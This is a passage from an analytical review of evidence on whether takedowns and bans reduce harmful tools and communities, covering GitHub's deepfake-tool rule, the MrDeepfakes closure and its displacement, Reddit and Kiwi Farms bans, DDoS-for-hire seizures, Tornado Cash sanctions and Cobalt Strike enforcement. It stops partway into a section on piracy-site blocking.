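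Developers had 30 days to comment, and many of the comments in GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools* were hostile. Some thought the wording so vague that it could cover almost any image generator. One commenter argued that a rule that spared general-purpose software might achieve little, because people commonly make deepfakes with Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image model, plus an adapter for a particular person. Another pointed out that developers could market a banned tool as something else. A third complained that GitHub had refused to act against software for cheating in online games, even though the software's only purpose was to spoil the games for other players.

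GitHub's staff replied that the rule would not affect Stable Diffusion or general-purpose tools made to work with it, and said much the same about uncensored AI models shared for research. They still expected the rule to "significantly limit the availability of tools configured for harm to a mass audience". They did not estimate how many such tools GitHub hosted or how many people used them, so nobody outside the company could later check the prediction. The rule took effect on 21 May with its wording unchanged.

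The developer of a leading face-swapping program wrote that GitHub would remove the project in three days. The developer talked of moving to another host and threatened to release a new, improved tool only to paying customers. GitHub's staff replied that they wanted the project to stay, with a few changes. Projects could no longer link to sites that promote and distribute nonconsensual intimate images, and this one linked to MrDeepfakes. The developer objected that the links led only to its forum.

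Those links mattered more than the developer suggested. Timmerman and colleagues had looked at thirty YouTube tutorials on making deepfakes, and 57 per cent linked to the GitHub page of this program or of a companion by the same developer. Videos that linked to or mentioned the two programs accounted for 87 per cent of all the views, or about 4.2 million. The main program's page in turn linked to MrDeepfakes eight times as a place to get help, so a beginner could go from a mainstream video site to a pornographic forum in two clicks. Removing the links would break that route but leave the software untouched. That would be sensible if friction deters newcomers in particular, but nobody has published figures on how many people followed the links.

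Sources disagree about whether GitHub removed the leading face-swapping program. Tucker and colleagues say that GitHub took down some projects specifically aimed at intimate images or disinformation and allowed others to make changes. NCOSE's *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, from a US group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, listed the program among several that GitHub had removed. According to its messages to the developer, however, GitHub asked for changes. The program was on GitHub in April 2025, so any removal was temporary.

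In a similar earlier case, GitHub suspended a popular interface for Stable Diffusion in late 2022 because the project linked to add-on files that helped people make sexual images of individuals who appeared to be minors. GitHub restored the project early in 2023 after the links were removed, according to NCOSE (2024). The project became GitHub's second most popular under the label "artificial intelligence" that year, so the suspension evidently did no lasting damage to its popularity. The suspension may have made the add-on files harder to find, which was its purpose, but again there are no figures.

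In January 2025, eight months after the new rule took effect, WIRED reported that projects for making nonconsensual sexual deepfakes were still available on GitHub. The report shows that enforcement was incomplete, but not whether GitHub had missed the projects or their developers had put them back, or whether there were fewer than before. GitHub has since proposed moving the rule from its misinformation policy to a separate policy on synthetic media and AI tools, which would also cover child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. Clearer wording may help moderators decide cases, but someone still has to report the project first.

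### Mistaken and unexplained removals

Stricter enforcement also removes projects that harm nobody. In late November and early December 2025, GitHub suspended a group of developers who made sex toy software and modifications for erotic computer games. The developers estimated that it took down 80 to 90 repositories containing the work of 40 to 50 people. One account held more than 40 repositories from over 30 contributors. 404 Media's *Content Moderation* reported that GitHub wouldn't explain the suspensions. Most of the developers never learned which rule they had supposedly broken, and several said they had taken care to keep explicit material out of their repositories.

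Projects with no sexual content have also disappeared from GitHub. PC Gamer's *An MVP of ultrawide patches for triple-A games* (2025) reported that a programmer known for patches that make big-budget games work on very wide screens lost an entire library from GitHub that year, apparently without explanation. Indicator's *GitHub restricting accounts with OSINT and dark web resources* reported that Roelof Temmingh, who created a well-known tool for investigators, was adding links to a page of resources for public-records research when the page and his whole account vanished from public view.

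None of these people is known to have been penalized under the deepfake rule, so their cases aren't evidence of how often it is misapplied, but they do show that removal also harms legitimate developers. The developer who made the game patches still had the files and could upload them again, as the developer of a banned deepfake tool could. In both cases, ordinary users who don't know where the project has gone are the most likely to lose access. That loss is the only benefit of banning a deepfake tool, but for the game patches it is purely a harm.

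### The missing download counts

Banned communities and code can come back within days, but none of these histories shows how many would-be users gave up. To estimate that, researchers would want to compare how many people were downloading a tool before its removal with how many obtained copies afterwards. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for any deepfake tool that GitHub removed, whether by downloads, forks or stars (which users give a project to bookmark it or show approval). One obstacle is that a project's public counters disappear with its page, so outsiders must have saved the numbers beforehand.

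The nearest thing to a before-and-after count is for the general face-swapping project that GitHub left alone in 2019. Gorwa and Veale report that it had more than 45,000 stars in autumn 2023, before the new rule. By May 2025, a year after the rule took effect, it had 53,832 stars, a rise of up to 20 per cent, and 13,379 forks, according to *GitHub topics* by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of public data on open-source software. But GitHub never removed this project, so the rise is not evidence of what a removal does. Stars are also a poor measure of decline, because they accumulate and people who lose interest in a program seldom withdraw theirs.

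Counting all projects with a relevant label wouldn't solve the problem either. Under "deepfakes", Ecosyste.ms lists software for making fakes alongside a collection of papers and code for detecting them. If a ban removed every abusive project and led researchers to publish more detectors, the total could stay the same.

Copyright cases involve much larger numbers, but these measure how many copies a complaint reached. In November 2026 GitHub acted against a network of 3,007 repositories linked to an unofficial attempt to run the game *Grand Theft Auto VI* on personal computers. That figure doesn't show how many people played it, according to GeekRadar's *Why one GTA VI takedown on GitHub covered 3,007 repositories* (2026). In another case, a complaint about four files affected more than 100,000 repositories because GitHub applied it to every fork of a program that unlocked paid features in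 a game-cheating app. According to Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*, the original project stayed online without the four files, and its developer then retired it and directed users to an alternative. Many of the forks' owners may never have opened their copies again.

Repeated complaints show that removal is rarely final. *GitHub-Säuberungsaktion von Nintendo* (Sobiraj, 2026) reported in August 2026 that GitHub had deleted 400 repositories at Nintendo's request. Less than three months later, Nintendo had more than 200 others removed, including copies of Yuzu, a program it had pursued before that lets people play Nintendo's games on other machines, according to *Nintendo's Latest Volley Of DMCA Takedowns Wipes Over 200 Nintendo Switch Projects* (Parker, 2026). The second batch may have been smaller because fewer copies remained, uploaders had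 moved to other hosts, or Nintendo's lawyers had searched for different things.

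## Controlled studies of banned and closed communities

When MrDeepfakes closed in May 2025, researchers could measure what GitHub's removals had left unknown. The sites most likely to receive its users kept dated posts, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could count activity there before and after the closure and compare it with a forecast. They found more deepfake activity than forecast on all three sites they examined. Most studies of other banned communities have found less activity afterwards, partly because the researchers counted it in different places.

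### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepFakes had about 611,000 public profiles by late 2023, according to *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*. Only 1,880 people had uploaded a video, and 657 of them had supplied more than 95 per cent of the videos. In July 2024 the site ranked among the 10,000 most popular websites in the world.

More than half of the threads on the site's forum were in the section on creation tools, and four out of five questions received a reply, typically within a few hours. When Google barred people from training deepfakes on its free cloud computers in May 2022, forum members soon began sharing ways around the ban. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* suggests that such bans still make deepfakes more expensive and difficult to create, perhaps enough to put off people with less money or skill. The site's closure removed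 the forum's help as well as the videos.

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. President Trump had already indicated that he would sign it. A week later MrDeepfakes shut down, with a notice blaming a "critical service provider" that had permanently withdrawn its service. Nobody has confirmed that the vote caused the withdrawal. But when forum members asked about a possible federal ban in February 2024, one staff member replied that it would be a reason to quit without feeling bad about it.

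### How Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured the effect

Because the vote and the closure came so close together, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated them as a single shock. They chose three sites where people share sexual images, and withheld the names of two to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a forum with 2.7 million registered users. It has a section for fakes, which may only depict adults with some public profile. Website B is an image board where uploaders choose their own tags, including "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities".

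The third site was 4chan, an anonymous forum, where the researchers counted posts on a board for sexual requests. They read the opening posts of 1,000 threads and classed 86 per cent as requests for fake sexual images. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, and posters often described them as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

For each section, they counted new posts every week for 48 weeks, up to the end of September 2025, including 23 weeks after the vote. On Websites A and B, they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who posted after at least two months without posting, so the count includes returning members as well as newcomers.

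Building each synthetic control from other sections of the same site helps because a redesign or a holiday lull should affect the fakes and comparison sections alike. The placebo tests excluded sections with too little activity or a poor fit before the vote.

| Site and section | Weekly count | Average difference from forecast | Rank in placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
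| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

Over the whole study period, the fakes section of Website A received roughly 1,500 posts a week, the "AI-generated" tag on Website B roughly 900, and the 4chan board roughly 10,000. Relative to these volumes, the estimated increases are large on Website A and 4chan and modest on Website B. These figures are strong evidence against a general fall in deepfake posting on the three sites, but weaker evidence that the vote and the closure caused the rise.

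### Other explanations for the rise

On Website A, posts began to rise above the forecast in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote, and the gap was plain by mid-April. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore repeated the calculation with a starting date of 16 March, when websites had to complete a risk assessment under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap barely changed, at 763 posts a week, but the ratio of the forecast's squared error after the event to its squared error before rose from 79 to 635. This is probably because the weeks of divergence no longer counted towards the error before the event. A break in mid-March thus fits the data better than one at the end of April.

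MrDeepfakes was still open in March, so its closure can't have started the rise. Users may have moved early because they expected the American law or stricter British enforcement, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest.

Improving AI tools could also have produced much of the gap. The fakes section of Website A has received 104,418 posts in total, 75,297 of them in the study year. Long-established genres of pornography are unlikely to grow that fast. A synthetic control can't correct for this difference, because a weighted average of sections never rises faster than the fastest-rising one.

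The results for Website B are hard to interpret for other reasons. The site introduced its "AI-generated" tag only recently, so part of the growth may come from uploaders learning to use it. The tag also covers any sexual image made with AI, whether or not it shows a real person. The older "Fakes" tag, for images altered to look like someone else, stayed close to its forecast. Uploaders may also have become warier of labels that point to a real victim and switched from "Celebrities" to "AI-generated", which would fit the fall in the first tag and the rise in the second. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

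4chan had been offline from 14 to 25 April and came back only three days before the vote. The request board and its forecast both took until about 19 May to return to their earlier trend, so the first weeks after the vote overlapped with the recovery from the outage. A backlog of requests could explain an early surge, but it could hardly explain an average of 3,294 extra posts a week for 23 weeks. The paper marks the result as significant because its p-value of 0.10 was the lowest the placebo test could give, but that p-value doesn't meet the usual standard of 0.05, so the result is better treated as suggestive.

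The new law may also have affected the comparison sections. The Act covers real intimate images as well as fakes, and several sections on Website A are for sharing material from creators' paid accounts. If members became more cautious in those sections, the forecast for fakes would be too low and the estimated rise too high.

### How much could have come from MrDeepfakes

Calculating a displacement share requires measuring both the fall at the closed site and the rise elsewhere, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not measure the fall. They do give a total of 48,734 posts for MrDeepfakes, which is 134 a week over about seven years. Even if all of that posting had moved to Website A, it would explain less than a fifth of the 737 extra posts.

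The total is unreliable, however. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro attribute it to *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, which instead reports 42,986 videos and 43,350 forum posts. Those data were collected in late 2023, some eighteen months before the closure. Together they come to 86,336, or about 290 a week since the site opened. The site grew quickly from 2021, so a lifetime average understates how busy it was at the end. But even if members had posted everything after the start of 2021, the average would have been under 600 a week. The closure could explain the whole rise on Website A only if MrDeepfakes had become busier still by 2025 and nearly all of its posting had moved to that one site.

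The larger total also weakens the paper's claim that each of the three sites had more activity in one year than MrDeepfakes had in seven. The fakes section of Website A had 75,297 posts in the study year, fewer than MrDeepfakes' videos and forum posts combined.

Posts on the two sites also differ. A post on Website A usually contains images, videos or links to them, while many of the forum posts on MrDeepfakes were technical questions. The closest match on MrDeepfakes is its videos, which averaged about 144 a week over the site's first five and three-quarter years. But a convincing face-swap video takes far more work than an AI image, so someone who used to upload one video a month might now post several images a week.

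An extra 111 newly active contributors a week on Website A for 23 weeks comes to about 2,560, more than the 1,880 people who had uploaded videos to MrDeepfakes by late 2023. Some may have been counted more than once because they returned after another long break. Others may have had MrDeepfakes accounts but only watched, then started posting or asking for images once their usual supply had gone. The rise on Website A is probably a mixture of these viewers, displaced uploaders and growth that would have happened anyway, but the data can't separate them.

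The counts also do not show what happened to the technical help. Ding and colleagues report that Telegram groups have recently served as creation communities for people using Grok to make sexual images. Newer tools like Grok need less instruction, so losing the MrDeepfakes guides may have hindered users less than it would have in 2020.

### Communities that Reddit banned

Reddit's bans of hateful forums had more encouraging results. In 2015 the company closed r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people, and the racist forum r/CoonTown. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) used more than 100 million posts and comments to compare members of the two forums with similar users elsewhere on Reddit. More members than expected stopped using the site. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 per cent, and the forums they moved to did not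 become significantly more hateful.

These results show that the ban worked for Reddit, but Chandrasekharan and colleagues counted activity only on Reddit, so they could not distinguish members who moved to another website from those who stopped posting altogether.

*When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (2021) followed users of 15 banned Reddit forums and measured whether they kept using each forum's distinctive vocabulary. The most active members were more likely to post less after the ban, while ordinary members often kept posting but dropped the forum's language. Bans had the most effect on white supremacist and fascist communities and hardly any on dark humour communities.

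An earlier study that Horta Ribeiro co-wrote, *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), followed two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. After Reddit restricted the forum in 2019, its moderators built a backup site and advertised it there. The other was r/Incels, a misogynist forum whose former members used Discord to organise their move. Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers on their new sites than on Reddit. But the people who followed r/The_Donald to its new site became more toxic, so the fall in posting overstates the fall in harm.

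An early decline after a ban may not last. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) note in *No Easy Way Out* that the standalone forums that replaced r/Incels later grew rapidly.

### The attempt to remove Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms, a forum that organises harassment, was harder to close because it ran on its own website. Its members had harassed a Canadian transgender activist, who in August 2022 started a campaign to make technology companies stop serving it. Cloudflare, which protected the site from attacks meant to overload it, withdrew on 3 September. A Russian competitor took over and withdrew two days later. Several companies that carry large parts of the world's internet traffic then blocked routes to the site. The forum went completely offline for about a week in September and again in October, but returned both times.

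Vu and colleagues counted the forum's posts, threads and users from July to December 2022, and all three fell by about half. A random day before Cloudflare's withdrawal has more posts than a random day after it about 94 per cent of the time. Outages on the later days exaggerate this difference, but the forum was still at about half its former level in December, after two months with little downtime. About 87 per cent of casual users left, compared with half of the core members.

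Members shifted to Telegram while the forum was down and mostly came back when it returned. The activity did not move to the forum's main rival, where posting hardly changed. The campaign also brought publicity. Worldwide searches for the forum rose sevenfold when Cloudflare acted, then fell within days. Many newcomers joined, and they became more toxic during their first weeks.

This was a before-and-after comparison without a synthetic control, but the disruption is still the most likely cause of the fall, because the forum had grown steadily for years and its rival saw no similar fall. The campaign's tweets dropped from nearly 900 a day at their peak to fewer than 100 within a few weeks, and the activist declared the forum dead and moved on. The forum then recovered with little opposition.

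### Why some communities shrank and others recovered

Part of the disagreement between the studies comes from where the researchers counted.

| Community | Where the researchers counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Two Reddit forums, 2015 | Reddit only | Many members left, and the rest used less hate speech |
| r/The_Donald and r/Incels | Reddit, then each community's own site | Less posting after the move |
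| Kiwi Farms, 2022 | The forum, its Telegram channels and a rival | Activity about halved |
| MrDeepfakes, 2025 | Three other sites | More posting than forecast |

Chandrasekharan and colleagues could measure losses where communities were banned but not gains on other websites, while Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could measure only the gains elsewhere. If Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had studied r/The_Donald by counting posts only at its new website, they would have found a large increase even though the community as a whole had become less active. The MrDeepfakes result is therefore compatible with a fall in total activity, although the size of the gain on Website A makes a large fall less likely.

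Real differences between the communities matter too. Reddit owns the servers its forums run on, so members lose their archive and meeting place when it deletes one. The owner of an independent forum can keep a backup and restore the forum at another address, as the owner of Kiwi Farms did. MrDeepfakes also had its own site, but its operators closed it instead of looking for new suppliers. Vu and colleagues conclude that cutting off a scattered community's suppliers one at a time is unlikely to work unless the authorities also arrest or otherwise deter the people who maintain it.

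Former MrDeepfakes users also had good alternatives. Website A already had a free section for fakes with a large audience. Similarly, two large websites for sex advertisements closed in 2018 after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, advertisements and visits to sites outside US jurisdiction increased significantly, according to research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite. Kiwi Farms members, by contrast, shared years of history and grudges that a rival site couldn't offer, so those who lost the habit of visiting had less reason to go elsewhere.

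Hate forums and deepfake forums also differ in what their users want. A casual member of Kiwi Farms who leaves may find other entertainment, but someone who wants a fake nude of a colleague still needs a tool or a person to make it. AI generators were making such images easier to produce just as MrDeepfakes closed, while no comparable change in technology was helping hate forums grow.

### Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act

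*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, can't show what enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act would do, because the law was barely in force when they collected their data. The criminal ban took effect on 19 May 2025, three weeks after the vote, and the duties on platforms a year later, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign of takedowns on any of the three sites. Their study tested the effect of news that a law was coming, together with the closure of one website.

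Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had to let people request the removal of intimate images. A request must identify the image, state a good-faith belief that it is nonconsensual, and give contact details, according to the National Law Review. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known copies. Platforms that fail to comply face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Act covers the images but does not ban the software that makes them.

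The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the platform duties. Shortly before they took effect, its chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Apple, Discord, Meta and Reddit, to remind them of the deadline (FTC, 2026). The agency also warned 12 nudify websites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). In its letter, the FTC complains that the recipient has no process for victims to request removal, but adds that this is not a formal finding that the recipient broke the law.

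A removal process will probably help most on sites that already cooperate. Website B appears to honour most removal requests and keeps a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers that have asked it not to host their material. Website A has no formal process, and its records suggest it is registered and hosted in Belize. On 4chan, posts disappear within days, often before a victim could find and report them.

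Prosecutors have also used the criminal ban. The Department of Justice has announced the arrests of two people accused of making and distributing deepfake pornography. In June 2026 the US government made its first seizure of web addresses under the Act, taking those of a site with hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos of famous women, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. French police arrested a suspect in Nice and seized cryptocurrency.

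That operation came closer than the closure of MrDeepfakes to what Vu and colleagues recommend, because the authorities pursued a person as well as the site. The Department of Justice gave no figures for the site's traffic or for later activity elsewhere. To tell whether the arrest had an effect, researchers would need traffic counts, starting well before June 2026, from the sites its visitors might move to.

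## Measured takedowns of other dual-use software and services

Before-and-after counts are missing for deepfake tools, but they exist for actions against the cryptocurrency tool Tornado Cash, the security-testing tool Cobalt Strike, film piracy sites and websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. In each case, a court, a police force or a government department backed the action, and internet companies helped carry it out. A platform acting alone has less power, so its bans would probably achieve less.

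### Websites that sell denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, often for a few dollars a month, to people who lack the skill to launch their own. Their customers include gamers who want to knock an opponent offline and teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam. Most use is illegal, though operators may present a booter as a way to test how much traffic a server can take. Booters are hosted services, and their attacks leave traces across the internet, so researchers can count attacks as well as visits to the booter websites.

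The earliest action was a platform ban in October 2016, when the largest hacking forum of the time closed its section for booters and banned their adverts. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the Aftermath* that customers scattered to Discord and Telegram channels, most of which promoted a single service, and that no central meeting place replaced the forum. The ban therefore moved the trade, but probably also made sellers harder for newcomers to compare. It had a lasting effect on what members thought they could do. When a rumour spread in early 2023 that the forum had relaxed its rules, members were surprised that no adverts had appeared, and one suggested that everyone still thought booters were banned.

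In December 2018 the FBI seized the web addresses of 15 booters. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, compared traffic before and after the seizure at a large internet exchange and two internet providers. They looked at reflected attacks, in which the attacker forges the victim's address on small requests to badly configured servers, which then send much larger replies to the victim. At the exchange, requests to one type of server fell to about 23 per cent of their earlier level over the next 30 days. At one of the providers, requests to another type fell to about 40 per cent. But neither the traffic that reached victims nor the number of systems under attack fell significantly.

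Kopp and colleagues point out that the badly configured servers stayed online for anyone else to use. That explains how attacks could continue, but not why requests fell so much more than replies. Some of the requests may have come from people scanning for usable servers. One seized booter returned within three days at an address registered six months earlier, and customers could still log in with their old accounts. Other research cited by Vu and colleagues did find fewer attacks for a few weeks after the same seizure.

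A larger campaign began on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those in operation. Police in the United States and Britain arrested seven people. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized another 13 addresses belonging to 11 booters, including nine they had already targeted in December. Some of the researchers had helped the police prepare the campaign, so they had no obvious reason to understate its success.

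Of the 48 booters taken down in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 taken down in the second wave came back, after a median of 42 hours. The median time between registering a new address and getting the site back online fell from eight hours to two.

The booters that returned had lost most of their visitors. Before the first wave, the seized domains received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, while their replacements settled at about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80 to 90 per cent, although these rounded visit counts imply 75 to 80 per cent. Many customers apparently didn't know where else to go. The researchers ran the notice that replaced the seized sites, and three-quarters of the IP addresses that reached it had visited only one of those sites. A major directory of booters had also shut down after the first wave, and search results were mostly news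 and legal warnings.

To find out whether attacks fell too, the researchers used four sources. Two were networks of decoy servers that record attempts to use them for reflected attacks. The others were alerts from the security company Netscout and the totals that booters publish to attract customers. A statistical model separated the effect of the seizures from the usual trend and seasonal changes:

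attacks expected after the seizures = attacks expected without them × eᵇ

Here *b* is the model's estimated effect. For the first decoy network, *b* was −0.50. Since e^−0.50 is 0.61, this means 39 per cent fewer attacks. The table gives the equivalent for each source.

| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | Fall after allowing for trend and season |
|---|---|---|
| First decoy network | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% |
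| Second decoy network | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout, attacks of the kind booters favour | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% |

All four falls are statistically significant, but their size is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first decoy network runs from a 3 to a 62 per cent fall. Vu and colleagues put the overall reduction at 20 to 40 per cent and treat this as an upper limit, because attacks often drop around Christmas anyway. Two of the four sources also showed a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no such operation.

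Attacks returned to their earlier level within about six weeks. The second wave had no significant effect in any of the four sources. Two large booters that together accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks had survived both waves, but most of the recovery came from new, smaller booters. If total attacks were back to normal while the seized booters had lost most of their customers, the displacement share must have been close to 1 by February 2023.

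Web traffic can also be a misleading measure of how many attacks a booter launches. Some booters sell capacity to other booters through an automated connection, so a site with few human visitors can still launch many attacks. Ten suppliers accounted for 97 per cent of the automated requests that reached the seized addresses. At one point a single customer was sending about 500 requests a day, apparently without noticing that the service was gone.

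Warnings may have been more cost-effective than seizures. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts telling people who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise, but the effect faded soon after the adverts ended. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

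### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash makes cryptocurrency transfers harder to trace. Transfers on the Ethereum network are public, so anyone who knows your address can see what you pay and receive. With Tornado Cash, users deposit a fixed amount in a shared pool and later withdraw it to a new address. If 1,000 people have each deposited one unit, an observer has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit. People use it for ordinary privacy, but criminals also use it to launder stolen money.

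On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, alleging that people had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019. The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury couldn't switch it off, because it runs on the Ethereum network and its developers had given up the ability to change it. GitHub removed the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts. A professor at Johns Hopkins University soon reposted the code for teaching and research. In September the Treasury explained that the sanctions did not stop Americans from copying or publishing the code, and GitHub put it back.

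In *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) measured how use of Tornado Cash changed after the sanctions. Because every transaction is public, they could count all deposits and withdrawals in the main pools. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined fall of 72 per cent. The number of new addresses using the service also dropped. Neither measure had recovered when the data ended in December 2023, almost 17 months after the sanctions.

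People withdrew large sums from the pools after the sanctions were announced, but deposits then built up again, and every pool except the one for the largest deposits ended up holding more on average than before. Those who stayed could therefore still hide among many deposits. But the largest pool had held most of the money, so the lasting fall there may have mattered most to anyone trying to launder millions. Brownworth and colleagues also think that having fewer users made the service less private. So losing casual users can make a privacy tool worse for committed ones, which isn't true of a face-swapping program.

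Use of Tornado Cash probably fell because the main websites for using it closed, some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transfers connected with it, and users feared breaking the law. Ethereum's network operators did not cause the fall. Most "builders", who collect transactions into blocks, kept accepting those from Tornado Cash, and other research found delays of only seconds. After a court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, some large builders started to refuse these transactions, and two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that still contained them. However, use had already fallen a year earlier.

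GitHub's removal of the code probably did little to reduce use. The code returned within weeks, yet use stayed low for more than a year. This is imperfect evidence, because the sanctions remained in force and the main websites were still closed. But it suggests that having an easy way to use the software and confidence that using it was legal mattered more than access to the source code.

The study has no comparison group for its count of transactions. Cryptocurrency prices had crashed in the months before the sanctions, and a large exchange collapsed that November, so some of the decline in transactions might have happened anyway. But the drop was too sudden for a general slump to be the main cause. The market value of the project's token peaked the day before the announcement and fell about 60 per cent within days, which suggests the sanctions came as a surprise.

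The sanctions' effect on crime is less clear. The data do not separate criminals from people who wanted privacy, and law-abiding users had the most reason to leave. Brownworth and colleagues did not count transfers through rival services, so the share of activity that moved to them is unknown. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because software that nobody controls is not property the Treasury can block. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025.

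### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for testing a company's defences. Security staff use it to imitate an intruder, moving through a network and controlling computers remotely. Criminals and government hackers use pirated copies in real attacks, often before they install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The program's owner, Fortra, can't delete copies they have already downloaded. But an intruder has to control the infected computers through a server on the internet, and investigators can find that server and ask its host to disconnect it.

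In March 2023 a US court gave Fortra, Microsoft and a health-sector security group permission to act against servers and web addresses that supported the pirated copies. The order also covered future takedowns, according to Axios' *Microsoft and cybersecurity firm Fortra go after top hacking tool* (2023), so the companies didn't need a new case each time criminals moved. Police forces ran a separate operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency. By July 2024 they had reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers had taken down 593, or 86 per cent.

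Fortra's *Update Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" fell by 80 per cent in two years. The figure comes from Fortra itself, which sells the program and helped run the campaign. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* adds that the average time between detecting a copy and taking it down fell to under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide.

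Faster takedowns could account for some of the 80 per cent fall. If criminals set up 100 servers a week and each lasts five weeks, 500 are online at any moment. If each lasts only one week, 100 are online, which is 80 per cent fewer, even though criminals are setting up as many as before. Having less time to use each server would make their work harder, but the fall would not mean that four-fifths of them had given up.

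Mandiant, a security company that investigates break-ins, separately records how often it finds Beacon, the part of Cobalt Strike that intruders install on a victim's computer.

| Year | Share of Mandiant's investigations in which it found Beacon |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% |
| 2021 | 28% |
| 2022 | 15% |
| 2023 | 10% |
| 2024 | 5% |
| 2025 | 2% |

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (2025) says the decline since 2021 "may reflect the success of this effort", meaning the police operation, which it dates from 2021. But half of the fall from 28 to 2 per cent had happened by 2022, before the court order and long before the coordinated takedowns of 2024. The court order therefore can't have started the decline, though the campaign may have kept it going. Security software may also have become better at recognizing Beacon, which would give intruders a reason to avoid it even without takedowns. Mandiant also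 reports that more and more break-ins involve no malware, because intruders use programs already on the victim's network.

Some attackers seem to have changed tools. Recorded Future, a company that tracks malicious servers, found that Cobalt Strike made up two-thirds of the control servers it detected for this type of software in 2024 (Recorded Future, 2025). The company's *2025 Year in Review* reports a share of about half and growth in several rivals. Recorded Future warns against reading too much into such comparisons, because it keeps adding ways to detect other tools, which lowers Cobalt Strike's share even if nobody switches.

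Cobalt Strike had not disappeared, either. In its *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), Bridewell, another security company, counted more than 6,000 internet addresses connected with Cobalt Strike in 2025, well ahead of any competitor. It found more variety in attackers' tools but no sign that any rival had displaced Cobalt Strike. This doesn't contradict Mandiant's 2 per cent, because a server can be online without being involved in a break-in that Mandiant investigates, and some servers may belong to legitimate testers.

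The effect on victims is less clear. Ransomware featured in 23 per cent of Mandiant's investigations in 2023 and 21 per cent in 2024, while Beacon's share halved. Ransomware then fell to 13 per cent in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). These figures cover only cases that clients brought to one company, so they can't show whether the campaign prevented any attacks. But the small change in 2024 is what we would expect if ransomware gangs could manage without Cobalt Strike.

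### Court-ordered blocking of piracy sites

British courts have ordered internet providers to block websites that offer pirated films and television programmes. The sites stay online, and customers can get round a block with a VPN. The orders covered one dominant site in 2012, 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) uses these differences to compare blocking a single site with blocking many at once.

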